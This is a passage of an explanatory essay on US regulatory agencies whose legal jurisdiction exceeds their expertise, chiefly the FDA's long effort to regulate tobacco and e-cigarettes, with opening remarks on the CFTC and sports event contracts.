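# When a regulator's legal reach exceeds its expertise: tobacco, crypto, event contracts and AI

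## What does it mean for a regulator's legal reach to exceed its expertise?

A regulatory agency is a government body that writes and enforces detailed rules for some part of economic life, such as medicines, aviation or banking. In the United States, Congress creates federal agencies by statute, and each can act only on the subjects Congress has put under it, so none has a general power to prevent harm. An agency's legal reach, which lawyers call its jurisdiction, is the products, people and conduct that a statute lets it regulate. Its expertise is the knowledge it needs to recognise, measure and reduce a given harm. An agency usually has both for the products Congress had in mind when it passed the law, but for products that came later it may have the reach and very little of the knowledge.

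The main American examples are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The FDA grew out of the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which, according to the agency, prohibited interstate commerce in adulterated and misbranded food and drugs. Diamantas (2026), the FDA's acting commissioner, describes its original job as regulating contaminated, misbranded and dangerous foods and medicines. In 1974 Congress replaced an office in the Department of Agriculture that oversaw futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed today, with the CFTC. The CFTC says its purpose was to protect traders and the public from fraud, manipulation and other abuses in the futures and options markets.

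The FDA, created in 1906, and the CFTC, created in 1974, now do work they were not designed for. The FDA also regulates cigarettes, and the CFTC oversees exchanges where people can in effect bet on football.

### How an agency gets its authority

*Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes a basic arrangement in which Congress sets broad goals in an "organic statute" (many lawyers say "enabling statute") and leaves the detail to a specialised agency. The statute defines the products or conduct the agency covers, sets the legal standard (the test the agency must apply, such as "safe and effective" for drugs), and gives the agency tools.

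Drug law shows why all of these matter. In 1937 a legally marketed toxic elixir killed 107 people, many of them children. The elixir was a drug, so it was already within the FDA's reach, but the 1906 Act did not require sellers to show beforehand that a drug was safe. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which, according to the FDA's summary, let the agency demand evidence of safety for new drugs, issue standards for food and inspect factories. The 1938 Act also widened the agency's reach, but for medicines like the elixir it changed only the test and the means of applying it.

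Regulators' tools vary considerably by statute. Sharma and Rozenshtein sort the common ones into rulemaking, adjudication, investigation and enforcement. In the usual form of rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, invites public comment, answers the comments and issues a binding rule. In adjudication, it applies existing law to a particular case. Investigators can issue subpoenas, run audits and require documents, and enforcement ranges from warnings and fines to lawsuits in federal court. Some agencies can also refuse a licence or keep a product off the market until they approve it.

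### Why definitions cover products that nobody foresaw

A company needs to know which agency it answers to before it sells anything, and a court needs a test it can apply to a particular product. It is fairly easy to establish what a product is made of, what form it takes and what its maker intends it to do, but often harder to establish how it will hurt people, especially when it is new. Drafters also know that companies will design products to fall outside a narrow definition, so they tend to add a catch-all.

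The definition of "drug" in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2011) covers articles for treating disease and also articles other than food that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Congress added those words in 1938 to reach products that had escaped the 1906 law. The definition of a medical device, available on govinfo, the government's online library of official documents, uses the same wording for instruments and machines. Read literally, the device definition covers a barbell. The question of whether it also covers a cigarette went to the Supreme Court.

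"Commodity" has a similar history. The definition in the Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC administers, begins with wheat, cotton, rice and corn and goes on to butter, eggs, Irish potatoes and livestock. Before 1974, according to the CFTC's history, its predecessor regulated only the farm goods that the Act named. The 1974 law gave the new commission exclusive jurisdiction over futures trading in all commodities, and the word now covers goods, services, rights and interests of nearly every kind. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, explains that the United States had left the gold standard in 1971, exchanges wanted to list futures on currencies and bonds, and a new agency whose contracts derived from goods sold in other markets needed a clear way to define its jurisdiction. About seven months after taking over from the Department of Agriculture, the commission approved a futures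 contract on US Treasury bills, although most futures trading at its creation, by the CFTC's account, was agricultural. The following spring it had to investigate a default on Maine potato futures.

Regulatory staff who knew potato futures could apply that knowledge to Treasury bill futures, because people cheat in both markets in much the same ways, by cornering supply, spreading false information or lying to customers. A broad legal definition is therefore not a problem in itself, but it becomes one when a new product fits the definition and causes harm in a different way. An event contract, for example, pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as a team winning a game. Even if it trades on an orderly exchange with no fraud or manipulation, a compulsive customer can lose money needed for rent.

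Congress widened the commission's reach again in 2010 to include most swaps, a broad class of derivatives. The statute, as FindLaw prints it, gives the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction, with some exceptions, over swaps and futures that trade on the kinds of exchange it registers. That exclusivity also matters to companies, because it may free them from other regulators.

### Four gaps

A mismatch is a gap between an agency's legal reach and what it would need to deal with a harm. The agency may lack knowledge, a suitable legal standard, tools, or capacity, which means the staff, money, data and time to use its expertise and powers. The usual complaint, that a regulator "doesn't understand" a new product, covers only the lack of knowledge. An invented case can help distinguish the other three.

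Suppose Congress had set up a Toy Safety Bureau in 1970. Its statute covers any article for play by children under twelve. The bureau may ban a toy that poses an unreasonable risk of physical injury, and it can inspect factories, limit lead in paint and order recalls. It employs chemists and mechanical engineers. Fifty years later, a company releases a talking stuffed bear with a microphone that sends whatever the child says to the company's servers. The company keeps the recordings and uses them to sell advertising. The bear is an article for play, so the bureau has authority over it from the day it goes on sale.

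The bureau's engineers can determine whether the bear's eyes come off in a toddler's mouth, but not what data the bear sends out. They also have no way to measure the harm to a child when a company holds three years of bedtime conversations. Some of this may be unknown to everyone, in which case hiring won't close the gap in the bureau's knowledge quickly.

Even if the bureau hired good privacy engineers and they worked out exactly what the bear does, the bureau would still have to let the company sell it. Its legal standard covers only physical injury, and recording a child causes none. Regulation may even help sales, since parents who see that the bear passed a federal safety test could easily assume the microphone is safe too.

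Now suppose Congress amends the standard to include unreasonable intrusions on a child's privacy. The bureau could then call the bear unlawful, but it could only recall bears and inspect the factory. The recordings are on a server, and the company can change what the bear collects with a software update after any inspection. The bureau would need the power to audit data systems and order data deleted, which nobody thought to give a toy regulator in 1970.

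Even if the bureau had those as well, it would still lack capacity. It has two privacy engineers to check four hundred models of talking toy. Its injury database draws on emergency room reports, so it would miss the privacy harm from a toy bear that listens to people.

An agency can lose capacity even in a field where the government has had the knowledge and the powers for generations. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, describes how, amid budget cuts, the network that tracks foodborne illness stopped requiring states to report Cyclospora, an intestinal parasite. By late July 2026, an outbreak from contaminated lettuce had sickened more than 11,500 people. Mukunda doesn't show that required reporting would have made the outbreak smaller, but the example fairly illustrates how an agency can lose track of a harm it understands well.

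Different people have to close different gaps. An agency can commission research or hire specialists itself if it has the budget, but only Congress can change its legal standard or give it new powers, and Congress also controls most of the money. If the standard leaves out a harm, an agency that hires experts will mostly understand the harm better without acting on it. One gap can also cause another, since an agency that is short of money for long enough ends up short of knowledge. Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that many agencies are chronically short of funds and can't match private salaries. Mukunda describes the problem for AI as recruiting a researcher who earns $1.5 million into a job that pays $150,000.

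An agency can also have expertise and not use it. Congress set up the CFTC as an independent agency, and for almost a century presidents could fire the heads of such agencies only for cause, which gave them some protection from the White House. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire them at will, with a partial exception for the Federal Reserve. Mukunda's conclusion that a non-partisan expert agency is now close to impossible to build seems too strong, since the head of the FDA has long served at the president's pleasure and the FDA has kept a large scientific staff. Still, the CFTC is less independent than it was in 1974.

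Conversely, a body can know a harm well and have no power over it. Sharma and Rozenshtein name the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to them, neither has direct powers of investigation, rulemaking or enforcement. Both work through guidelines that companies often adopt voluntarily. These can do a lot of good among companies that already want to behave well, which probably don't include the maker of the talking bear. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, is in a similar position, and it may be losing its expertise too, since Mukunda reports that much of its technical staff has left.

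### Who draws the boundaries

Jacob Gersen, a law professor, argued in a 2006 article on overlapping and underlapping jurisdiction that legislatures choose these boundaries and can use them to steer agencies. He restates the idea in a later chapter, *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), which explains that Congress settles two things when it grants authority over a field. It decides whether one agency or several will have that authority (exclusivity), and whether the grant covers all of the field or only part of it (completeness). Jurisdictions overlap where two agencies hold authority over the same ground, and there is underlap where neither does. A mismatch between an agency's legal reach and its expertise is easy to mistake for full coverage, because an agency does have jurisdiction over the product, but for the child with the bear the effect is the same as underlap.

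More surprisingly, Gersen suggests that Congress might leave a boundary vague on purpose. If it's unclear which of several agencies has authority over a subject, each has a reason to build expertise and stake a claim. Legal reach would then come before expertise by design. One drawback, which Gersen credits to the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, is that agencies may simply race to be first.

The scheme also works only if agencies want more jurisdiction, and Gersen himself reports mixed evidence on whether they do. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted for years that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and the FDA long said the same about tobacco.

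Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give less flattering explanations. Congressional committees try to win a share of any new authority for the agencies they oversee. In 2009, for example, the chair of the House Agriculture Committee insisted that the Department of Agriculture, not the EPA, should certify farm emissions offsets in a climate bill. Other boundaries are compromises between lawmakers who trust different agencies. Still others are accidents that result from many statutes passed over many years, and the final arrangement "may be something no one would vote for again". Accident explains the cases that follow at least as much as strategy does. Congress plainly chose a wide definition of "commodity" in 1974, but it's hard to believe that it was choosing a regulator for sports betting.

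An agency can end up with a mismatch by four routes:

- Congress assigns it the product. This is how the CFTC got swaps in 2010, and how the FDA finally got tobacco in 2009, under a definition that the National Academies Press reprints: any product "made or derived from tobacco that is intended for human consumption".
- A court reads the statute broadly. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases, over the EPA's objection. Freeman and Rossi add that the ruling created a potential overlap with the agency that regulates cars' fuel economy.
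- The agency claims the product, as the FDA did with cigarettes in the 1990s.
- A company designs its product to fit the agency's definition. A firm that would rather not face one regulator, or fifty state ones, can shape what it sells so that it falls under another. Sports event contracts came to the CFTC largely in this way.

None of these routes guarantees a mismatch. The EPA already knew a great deal about air pollution when the Court gave it authority over greenhouse gases. But the routes differ in what the agency gets along with the product. When Congress makes the assignment, it can write a new standard, add tools and vote money in the same bill, though it may not do so. On the other three routes, the agency gets only the product and has to regulate it under existing law. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) use the term "regulatory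 debt" for what builds up when governments rely on laws meant for other purposes and industries. The term compares this to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder.

Such arrangements are hard to undo. Freeman and Rossi expect that, even where nobody planned the arrangement, committees will give up oversight reluctantly, agencies will fight for their authority and budgets, and clients will defend their agencies.

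## What happened when the FDA took on tobacco?

For decades the FDA maintained that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes. Their makers claimed no medical benefit, so the agency did not consider cigarettes drugs or devices. In the 1980s and 1990s, R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris introduced cigarette substitutes that they claimed produced fewer toxic substances. The big health charities considered this close enough to a health claim to petition the FDA to regulate the new products. According to *The Regulatory Capture of FDA's Tobacco Policy* (Weiss, 2024), FDA commissioner David Kessler replied in 1994 that he would reconsider the agency's authority over tobacco products generally, because he had evidence that companies were controlling nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted.

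### The 1996 rule

The legal definition of a drug covers articles "intended" to affect the body. Nobody doubted that nicotine affects the body, but no company advertised that effect, and in April 1994 the heads of the major cigarette companies denied under oath to a House subcommittee that nicotine was addictive. The FDA argued that a company that adjusts nicotine to sustain addiction intends the effect, whatever its advertisements say. By that reasoning, nicotine was a drug and the cigarette was a device for delivering it.

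The final rule, published in August 1996, barred sales to under-18s, made shops check identification, and restricted vending machines and advertising that children were likely to see. It did not require changes to the cigarette itself. FDA investigators had looked at whether manufacturers could remove carcinogens or cut nicotine below the level that sustains addiction, but, as Weiss points out, the rule required neither. Nearly all smokers start before eighteen, so the agency expected that fewer teenage starters would eventually mean fewer adult smokers. In the meantime, it offered little to the tens of millions who already smoked.

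### *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*

The cigarette companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's majority opinion did not turn on whether nicotine fits the definition of a drug. She argued from what would follow if it did:

1. The law requires the FDA to ensure that any drug or device on the market is safe and effective for its intended use. "Safe" doesn't mean harmless. A toxic cancer treatment can pass, because the patient stands to gain more than they lose.
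2. The FDA had found that cigarettes were unsafe and that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Cigarettes had no therapeutic benefit to set against those deaths.
3. Given those findings, the agency could not stop at age limits and advertising rules. The law forbids the sale of a device that is dangerous when people use it as its label suggests. The FDA would also have had to put cigarettes in the strictest class of devices, whose makers must show safety before they may sell, and no cigarette company could do that.
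4. Congress had decided that cigarettes would stay on sale. Since 1965 it had passed six statutes on tobacco and health, dealing with matters such as warnings and advertising, and none of them banned the product. An older law called tobacco marketing one of the country's greatest basic industries.
5. The drug law would therefore have forced a ban that Congress had ruled out, so Congress could not have meant the drug law to cover cigarettes.

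The FDA answered the third step by arguing that a sudden ban would leave millions of addicted people in withdrawal and create a black market, perhaps in more dangerous cigarettes, so keeping cigarettes on sale was safer for the public. O'Connor accepted that this might be good health policy. But the statute required the agency to judge whether a product was safe for the people using it, and the FDA was judging whether the country would be better off with the product on sale.

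O'Connor also noted that Congress had passed its tobacco statutes while the FDA was repeatedly saying it had no jurisdiction, and had rejected bills that would have given the agency that power. She reasoned that Congress was unlikely to have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance so indirectly. Courts have since used that passage against other agencies.

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote a dissent joined by three colleagues. He thought that the Act's wording covered cigarettes and that its basic purpose, protecting public health, supported that reading. He denied that the Act forced a ban, since the FDA could choose among remedies and could consider that the harshest one might do more harm than good. He observed that, on the majority's reading, a law aimed at unsafe drugs and devices could not reach one that the Court itself regarded as unsafe. In his view, the later tobacco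 statutes neither gave the FDA jurisdiction nor took it away, and the failed bills proved little. He said the agency had changed its mind because it had new evidence of what the companies intended. He also thought the public would notice a regulatory decision this important and could hold the president's administration responsible for it.

Breyer probably had the stronger argument about the definition, but the majority had the stronger one about the rest of the statute, which is written throughout for products that might do a patient some good.

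The Court based its decision on the legal standard. The FDA's scientists understood nicotine as well as anyone in government, and the agency had already approved nicotine gum and patches to help people quit. They may have known less about why teenagers take up smoking, but the Court did not base its decision on that. Unlike the invented toy bureau, whose legal standard was too narrow to cover the microphone in the bear, the FDA had a standard so severe that applying it honestly would have meant banning a product that about a quarter of American adults used.

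The states achieved some of the rule's aims without the FDA. Their attorneys general had been suing the tobacco companies since 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers, and nearly all of them settled together in 1998. The companies agreed to stop advertising outdoors, using cartoons and targeting young people. By Weiss's figures, they had paid the states almost $160 billion by 2023.

### What Congress gave the agency in 2009

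Congress gave the FDA the authority it had lacked in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The act required the FDA to reissue most of the 1996 rule, which the agency did the following year. It also dealt with the contradiction that had decided the case by letting the FDA set standards for what goes into a cigarette and how companies sell it, but not ban all cigarettes or any other whole category of smoked tobacco.

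For tobacco, the Act replaces the "safe and effective" standard with a new test of whether an action is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Lindblom, in *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"* (2020), explains that Congress wrote this test because the FDA could not regulate tobacco under the drug standard. For a new product, the agency must weigh risks and benefits to the whole population, both smokers and non-smokers. It must consider whether the product makes existing users more or less likely to quit and other people more or less likely to start. The FDA offered very similar reasoning in 1996, but the Court held that the old statute did not allow it.

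An example with invented numbers illustrates the test. Suppose smoking does a person 10 units of harm and a particular e-cigarette does 1. If 100 smokers switch completely, total harm falls by 900 units. Each teenager who takes up the e-cigarette but would never have smoked adds 1 unit, so the product does net good if fewer than 900 such teenagers start. Now suppose one in ten of them goes on to cigarettes. The average harm per teenager rises to 1.9 units, and the break-even point falls to about 470. The e-cigarette is equally toxic in both cases, but the answer depends on how people are expected to behave. A pharmacologist can measure what is in the vapour, but forecasting behaviour takes people who study addiction, marketing and adolescents.

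Lindblom, who directed policy at the FDA's tobacco centre from 2011 to 2014, finds that the statute doesn't define "appropriate" or settle how large or how likely a health gain must be, or how much risk of a net loss the agency may accept. By 2020 the FDA had issued no final rule or guidance that defined the test more precisely, and the courts had done little to clarify it. Lindblom also stresses that the test bars the FDA from adopting a rule that fails it but doesn't oblige the agency to adopt any rule.

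The Act created a Center for Tobacco Products inside the FDA. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Green, 2020) explains that tobacco companies fund the centre entirely through user fees, while the FDA's other centres generally draw on a mix of fees and ordinary appropriations. The law set the total for each year, rising to $712 million in 2019 and staying there, with no adjustment for inflation. Congress must renew the FDA's drug fees every five years, but the tobacco fees never expire, so the industry has less chance to bargain over them. The weakness is that only the six classes of product named in the Act are subject to fees, and cigarettes accounted for about 86% of the money in 2020. E-cigarettes are not among the six, and the FDA concluded that it could not charge their makers anything.

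Any product that was not on the US market on 15 February 2007, or that its maker has changed since, counts as new and needs the FDA's permission. There are three ways to get it:

- **A premarket application**, the full review. The company must show that marketing the product would be appropriate for the protection of the public health, with reports on health risks, ingredients and manufacturing.
- **Substantial equivalence**. The company shows that the product has the same characteristics as an eligible older one, or that any differences raise no different questions of public health.
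- **An exemption** from showing equivalence, for minor changes to additives in a product already legally on sale.

A company that wants to advertise its product as less harmful needs a further order, for a "modified risk" product.

These rules favour older products. A cigarette on sale in early 2007 needs no review, and the maker of a slightly different one can usually show that it resembles an older cigarette. An e-cigarette resembles almost nothing sold in 2007, so its maker faces the full premarket review. From 2015 to December 2019, by Green's figures, the FDA cleared more than 1,100 products as substantially equivalent and 14 through the full premarket review. During the 2009 debate, Senator Richard Burr worried that companies might find the standard impossible to meet, and that it would keep less harmful products off the market.

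### Twenty-six million applications

The 2009 Act immediately covered cigarettes, roll-your-own and smokeless tobacco, and let the FDA extend it to other tobacco products by rule. The agency did not extend it to e-cigarettes until 2016. By then millions of separate products were on sale, and all of them now needed authorisation. In 2017 the FDA postponed the deadline for applications to 2021 for cigars and other products that burn, and to 2022 for e-cigarettes. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ruled for them and set a new deadline, which eventually fell on 9 September 2020.

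Companies had to apply before the FDA finalised its rule on what applications must contain. The agency issued guidance on e-cigarette applications in June 2019, but did not finalise the rule until 2021. According to *Tobacco Products* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, the FDA received just over a thousand applications in 2018 and 2019 combined, and more than 25 million in 2020 and 2021.

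FDA's *Tobacco Product Applications* page explains that the agency counts each product as a separate application, even when a company submits many together. One company covered more than 17 million products in a single filing. The table adds up five fiscal years, from October 2019 to September 2024, using data from FDA's *PMTA Metrics for Acceptance, Filing and Review/Action Phases* (2026), which the agency says are accurate to within about 10%.

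| What happened to premarket applications | Products |
|---|---|
| FDA received | 26.6 million |
| FDA refused to accept, as incomplete or otherwise deficient | 19.6 million |
| FDA refused to file, for lack of information needed for scientific review | 5.2 million |
| FDA denied | 1.3 million |
| FDA authorised | 44 |

Thirty-four of the 44 were e-cigarettes, or roughly one for every 780,000 applied for. Critics of the agency like to cite figures of this kind, but this one mostly reflects the paperwork, since the FDA turned away about 93% of the products before any reviewer considered the science in depth. Of the products that reached a decision to grant or deny, it authorised about one in 30,000. That is still extremely few, though this figure also counts each combination of flavour and strength that a small company applied for as a separate product.

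The statute gives the FDA 180 days to decide. GAO found that reviews completed from 2018 to 2025 took 507 days on average, and that almost 132,000 products still had no completed review at the end of 2025. The 507-day average isn't strictly comparable with the legal deadline, because the 180 days start only when the agency has a complete application. The FDA had goals for its scientific review phase but did not know how long that phase was taking, because its data system could not track the steps. Altria (2026), the largest US cigarette company, alleges in a lawsuit that the agency has never complied with the deadline, even for the products the Act covered from the start.

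During the long wait for applicants, importers kept shipping unauthorised e-cigarettes, mostly from China, and shopkeepers could not easily tell which products were legal. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA and customs officers seized more than 6.5 million unauthorised e-cigarettes worth well over $100 million in two joint operations, according to the FDA's annual report to Congress, *Tobacco Regulation Activities*. The FDA also refused entry to over 9,000 tobacco products that year, up from 100 two years earlier.

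Some e-cigarette makers tried to avoid FDA regulation by switching to synthetic nicotine, because the Act defined a tobacco product as one made or derived from tobacco. Congress extended the Act to cover synthetic nicotine in March 2022, and the FDA then received applications for nearly a million more products.

Many companies that lost on the merits sued, and one dispute reached the Supreme Court as *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. The FDA had denied applications from two small sellers of flavoured e-liquid. It reasoned that sweet flavours attract teenagers, so a company had to show that its flavours helped adult smokers quit or switch more than tobacco flavour did. It wanted evidence from a randomised trial, a study following users over time, or something comparably strong. The companies said the agency had earlier told them that long-term studies might not be necessary, and the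 federal appeals court in New Orleans strongly agreed with them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling, finding the denials consistent enough with the FDA's earlier statements. However, the FDA had not read the companies' plans for keeping products away from children, after calling such plans critical, and the Court told the lower court to reconsider whether that error made any difference.

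The FDA won most of what it wanted, but the Court left the agency to decide case by case how much benefit to adults would outweigh a given risk to teenagers.

### Rules that never took effect

Reviewing new products does nothing about the cigarettes already on sale, which cause most of the deaths. The FDA has to write rules for those, and its record of doing so is poor. In *Is the FDA Nicotine-Reduction Rule for Cigarettes Dead?* (2025), an article for the Food and Drug Law Institute, Lindblom argues that in sixteen years the agency had not put into effect a single final rule that would significantly reduce the harm from tobacco and nicotine.

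Congress had ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packs, and the FDA issued them in 2011. The next year a federal appeals court struck them down for violating the companies' freedom of speech. Health groups then sued to make the agency try again, and it produced a second set in March 2020. Industry lawsuits were still blocking those in August 2025. The delay may have done less harm than it seems, since the FDA had estimated that the 2011 warnings would reduce smoking only slightly.

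A ban on menthol cigarettes got further before it failed. African-American and public health organisations sued to force action, and the FDA proposed a ban in 2022, which persuaded the court to dismiss the case. The Biden administration repeatedly delayed the final version. The Trump administration withdrew the proposal on 21 January 2025, a day after taking office.

Cutting nicotine to a level that doesn't sustain addiction is probably the strongest measure the Act allows. In 2018 the health secretary and the FDA commissioner called it their top priority in tobacco control, but a year later the administration dropped it from the regulatory agenda without explanation. The FDA formally proposed the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. By August the new administration had neither withdrawn it nor expressed support for it.

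Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for this. The FDA had studied low-nicotine cigarettes as early as the 1990s, and it had a legal standard written for the purpose. But the White House budget office reviews every major rule and can delay one indefinitely unless Congress or a court sets a deadline. Lindblom notes that both sets of graphic warnings had such a deadline, while the menthol and nicotine rules did not. A specialised agency may know what would work but be unable to do it without the president's support.

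The agency's own management was also at fault. In 2022 the commissioner, Robert Califf, asked the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, for an outside review of the centre's rules and guidance, application reviews, enforcement and public communication. The foundation's panel found that the centre had "struggled to function as a regulator" and that outside pressures had forced it to work mainly in a "reactive mode" (Axios, *FDA's tobacco arm "struggled to function as a regulator"*, 2022). The first of the panel's fifteen recommendations was a five-year strategic plan. The centre published one in December 2023, fourteen years after it opened.

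### Staff and policy since 2025

The centre had almost 1,200 employees in September 2024. In April 2025 its director, Brian King, lost his post in a wave of cuts at the health agencies. Lindblom reports that the cuts also eliminated the team that drafted the centre's rules, but the FDA counted 24 people in the Office of Regulations that September. The centre ended the fiscal year with 1,090 staff, including 97 on paid leave awaiting dismissal. The administration later cancelled the dismissals and brought everyone back.

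The centre did not lack money that year. It carried $374 million of unspent fees into 2026, considerably more than usual, because the health department had ordered it to cut its spending. The staffing problems began before the cuts. GAO's *FDA* (2026), a review of the whole agency's duties and funding, described earlier trouble in recruiting, retaining and training staff, which had weakened the agency's oversight of food, drugs and tobacco.

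Even so, the centre cut its backlog by about 70% during 2025, according to Koplow (2026) in *CTP Acting Director Statement*. A pilot programme for nicotine pouches produced its first decisions, six authorisations, three months after scientific review began. Reviewers had asked companies for missing information during the review, which was apparently a new practice. GAO considers it too early to tell whether such changes will speed up reviews in general.

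In May 2026 the FDA abruptly changed policy, publishing guidelines that let companies sell certain nicotine products before the agency had fully reviewed them. The Associated Press reported that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the document the night before, and that the agency skipped the usual period for public comment (*FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches*, 2026). Industry lobbyists close to the White House had been complaining for months about the commissioner, Marty Makary, who resigned soon afterwards. Reuters cited current and former officials who thought the change could bring hundreds more products to market (Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice, *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, 2026). Health groups, paediatricians and parents sued in July (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Public Health Groups, Pediatricians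 and Parents Sue FDA*, 2026).

That same May the agency authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by a small Los Angeles company called Glas. Smokers in a three-month study who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes. But the mango and blueberry versions did not do better than tobacco flavour by a statistically significant margin, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). The FDA had denied over a million flavoured products because they lacked evidence of a benefit over tobacco flavour. It said Glas didn't need that evidence because users must unlock each device with an age-checking phone app, which made teenagers unlikely to use it. That may be a good argument, but the agency made it in a six-page memo that doesn't give the number of smokers in the study. Its memo on Juul's menthol products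 the year before ran to more than ninety pages.

FDA scientists had approved several Glas flavours in February, but an official who reported to Makary blocked them. The agency later let the product through with very little published reasoning. Political appointees therefore overruled the reviewers at first, but the final decision was one the reviewers had supported.

The companies are still fighting the FDA in court. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds are challenging the 2021 rule on premarket applications. They argue that slow reviews hold back their products while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* (2026). On 28 September 2026 the FDA (2026) said it intended to consider replacing the rule, citing its own experience, the illicit market and a lawsuit in Texas. The same day, Truth Initiative published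 *FDA Must Maintain Strong Scientific Review Process for New Tobacco Products* (2026). The libertarian magazine Reason said in *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) that the reforms could reduce harm by clearing the backlog.

### How much of the fall in smoking is the FDA's doing?

Between 2009 and 2023, the share of American adults who smoke cigarettes fell from 20.6% to 11.5%. King (2024) told Congress, while he was still the centre's director, that its work contributed to the fall (*Evaluating FDA Human Foods and Tobacco Programs*). The timing helps his case, because the rate had barely moved in the four years before the Act. It was 20.9% in 2005, according to *The Center for Tobacco Products* by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and is mostly critical of the centre.

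But Congress also raised the federal cigarette tax in 2009, from 39 cents a pack to $1.01. States and cities were raising their own taxes and banning smoking indoors, and millions of smokers later tried e-cigarettes, which the FDA had not authorised. The agency's strongest measures, on menthol and nicotine, never took effect, so they can't explain any of the decline in smoking.

The measures that did take effect were aimed at the young. The FDA has enforced the age limit through more than 1.5 million shop inspections. It also ran an advertising campaign, "The Real Cost", which it estimates stopped up to 587,000 people aged 11 to 19 from starting to smoke between February 2014 and November 2016. This is the most specific evidence of an effect, but it is an upper figure from the agency that paid for the campaign. Even if it is right, preventing teenagers from starting does little to reduce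 the adult smoking rate for some years. The FDA was probably responsible for a modest part of the fall in smoking among the young and a small part of the fall among adults.

The FDA's effect on youth vaping is harder to judge, because vaping rose under the agency's authority before it fell. By 2019 about 5.4 million middle and high school students had used an e-cigarette in the past month. The FDA had then had authority over e-cigarettes for three years, and the application deadline had been postponed for two of them. King testified that youth vaping has fallen by more than 70% since its peak. Over the same period Congress raised the tobacco age to 21, the pandemic closed schools, and an outbreak of lung injuries among vapers killed 60 people by January 2020 and must have frightened many others. The FDA also ran a vaping campaign aimed at teenagers from 2018, cracked down on some flavoured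 products from early 2020, and later used fines and seizures. King doesn't try to separate these causes, and it may not be possible now.

### Capture or caution

Weiss argues that health charities captured the FDA's tobacco policy. Economists use "regulatory capture" for an outside interest taking over an agency's agenda, and when companies fund their own regulator, the usual charge is that they control it. Weiss instead names the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Truth Initiative, the American Lung Association and others, and he says that funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies turned them against e-cigarettes. In his account, Congress meant the Act to help smokers move to less harmful products, and the charities pushed the FDA away from that purpose.

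Weiss worked for the e-cigarette maker NJOY from 2012 to 2023, mostly as a senior lawyer, so he has seen the process closely but from one side. The 2022 review he relies on only partly supports him, because the passage he quotes blames pressure from the regulated industry as well as from public health advocates. The charities he says control the agency have also had to sue it repeatedly, over the postponed deadline, the graphic warnings, menthol and now the 2026 guidelines. Weiss could reply that lawsuits are how they steer it. The menthol case gives that some support, since the FDA proposed the ban to end the suit, but the charities never got the ban.

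The case for industry influence has grown stronger since he wrote. A subsidiary of Reynolds American gave $8.5 million to the main political committee supporting Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and Altria gave $1 million to his inauguration. The administration withdrew the menthol rule and then loosened the rules on vapes and pouches. This doesn't prove that the donations bought the policy, because the administration opposed new regulation generally. Overall, the centre looks more like an agency that gives way to whichever side is pressing harder than one captured by the industry.

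A simpler complaint is that the centre keeps safer products from adult smokers. The Hoover Institution published a version of it while the centre's first director, Lawrence Deyton, was still in charge, arguing that officials were letting politics override science. R Street says that the centre has focused on the 2017 and 2018 surge in teenage vaping and overlooked adults, and that e-cigarettes are up to 95% less harmful than cigarettes. That figure comes from the judgement of an expert panel, so it is less certain than it looks. But few on either side dispute that vaping is much less dangerous than smoking, at least in the short term, and the FDA accepts this each time it authorises an e-cigarette.

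King argues that the FDA followed the law by authorising products whose makers sent in adequate evidence and refusing the rest. No other part of the agency has ever received applications for millions of products almost at once, and the centre had to handle them on a flat budget, with no money from the companies that applied. The figures mostly support him on the refusals. They support him less on speed, or on the seven years the FDA took to claim authority over e-cigarettes, because a centre that had started regulating them in 2010 would have faced a much smaller market.

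The rest of the disagreement is about how many teenagers would have to start vaping to outweigh a given number of adults quitting cigarettes. The Act tells the FDA to count both groups but doesn't say how to weigh them against each other. R Street Institute's *Making It Easier to Leave Cigarettes Behind* (November 2026) proposes judging any reform by whether it helps adults give up cigarettes without making it easier for young people and other non-users to start, which is nearly the test Congress wrote in 2009.

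## How did a futures regulator come to oversee bets on sports?

The FDA spent years fighting for authority over cigarettes. The CFTC came to oversee sports bets with far less effort, because exchanges certified that their own sports contracts were lawful and the commission decided not to stop them. Laws that Congress passed in 1974, 2000 and 2010 made this possible. The senators who discussed sports in 2010 seem to have thought they were giving the CFTC a way to keep bets on the Super Bowl off the futures exchanges.

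### New contracts before 2010

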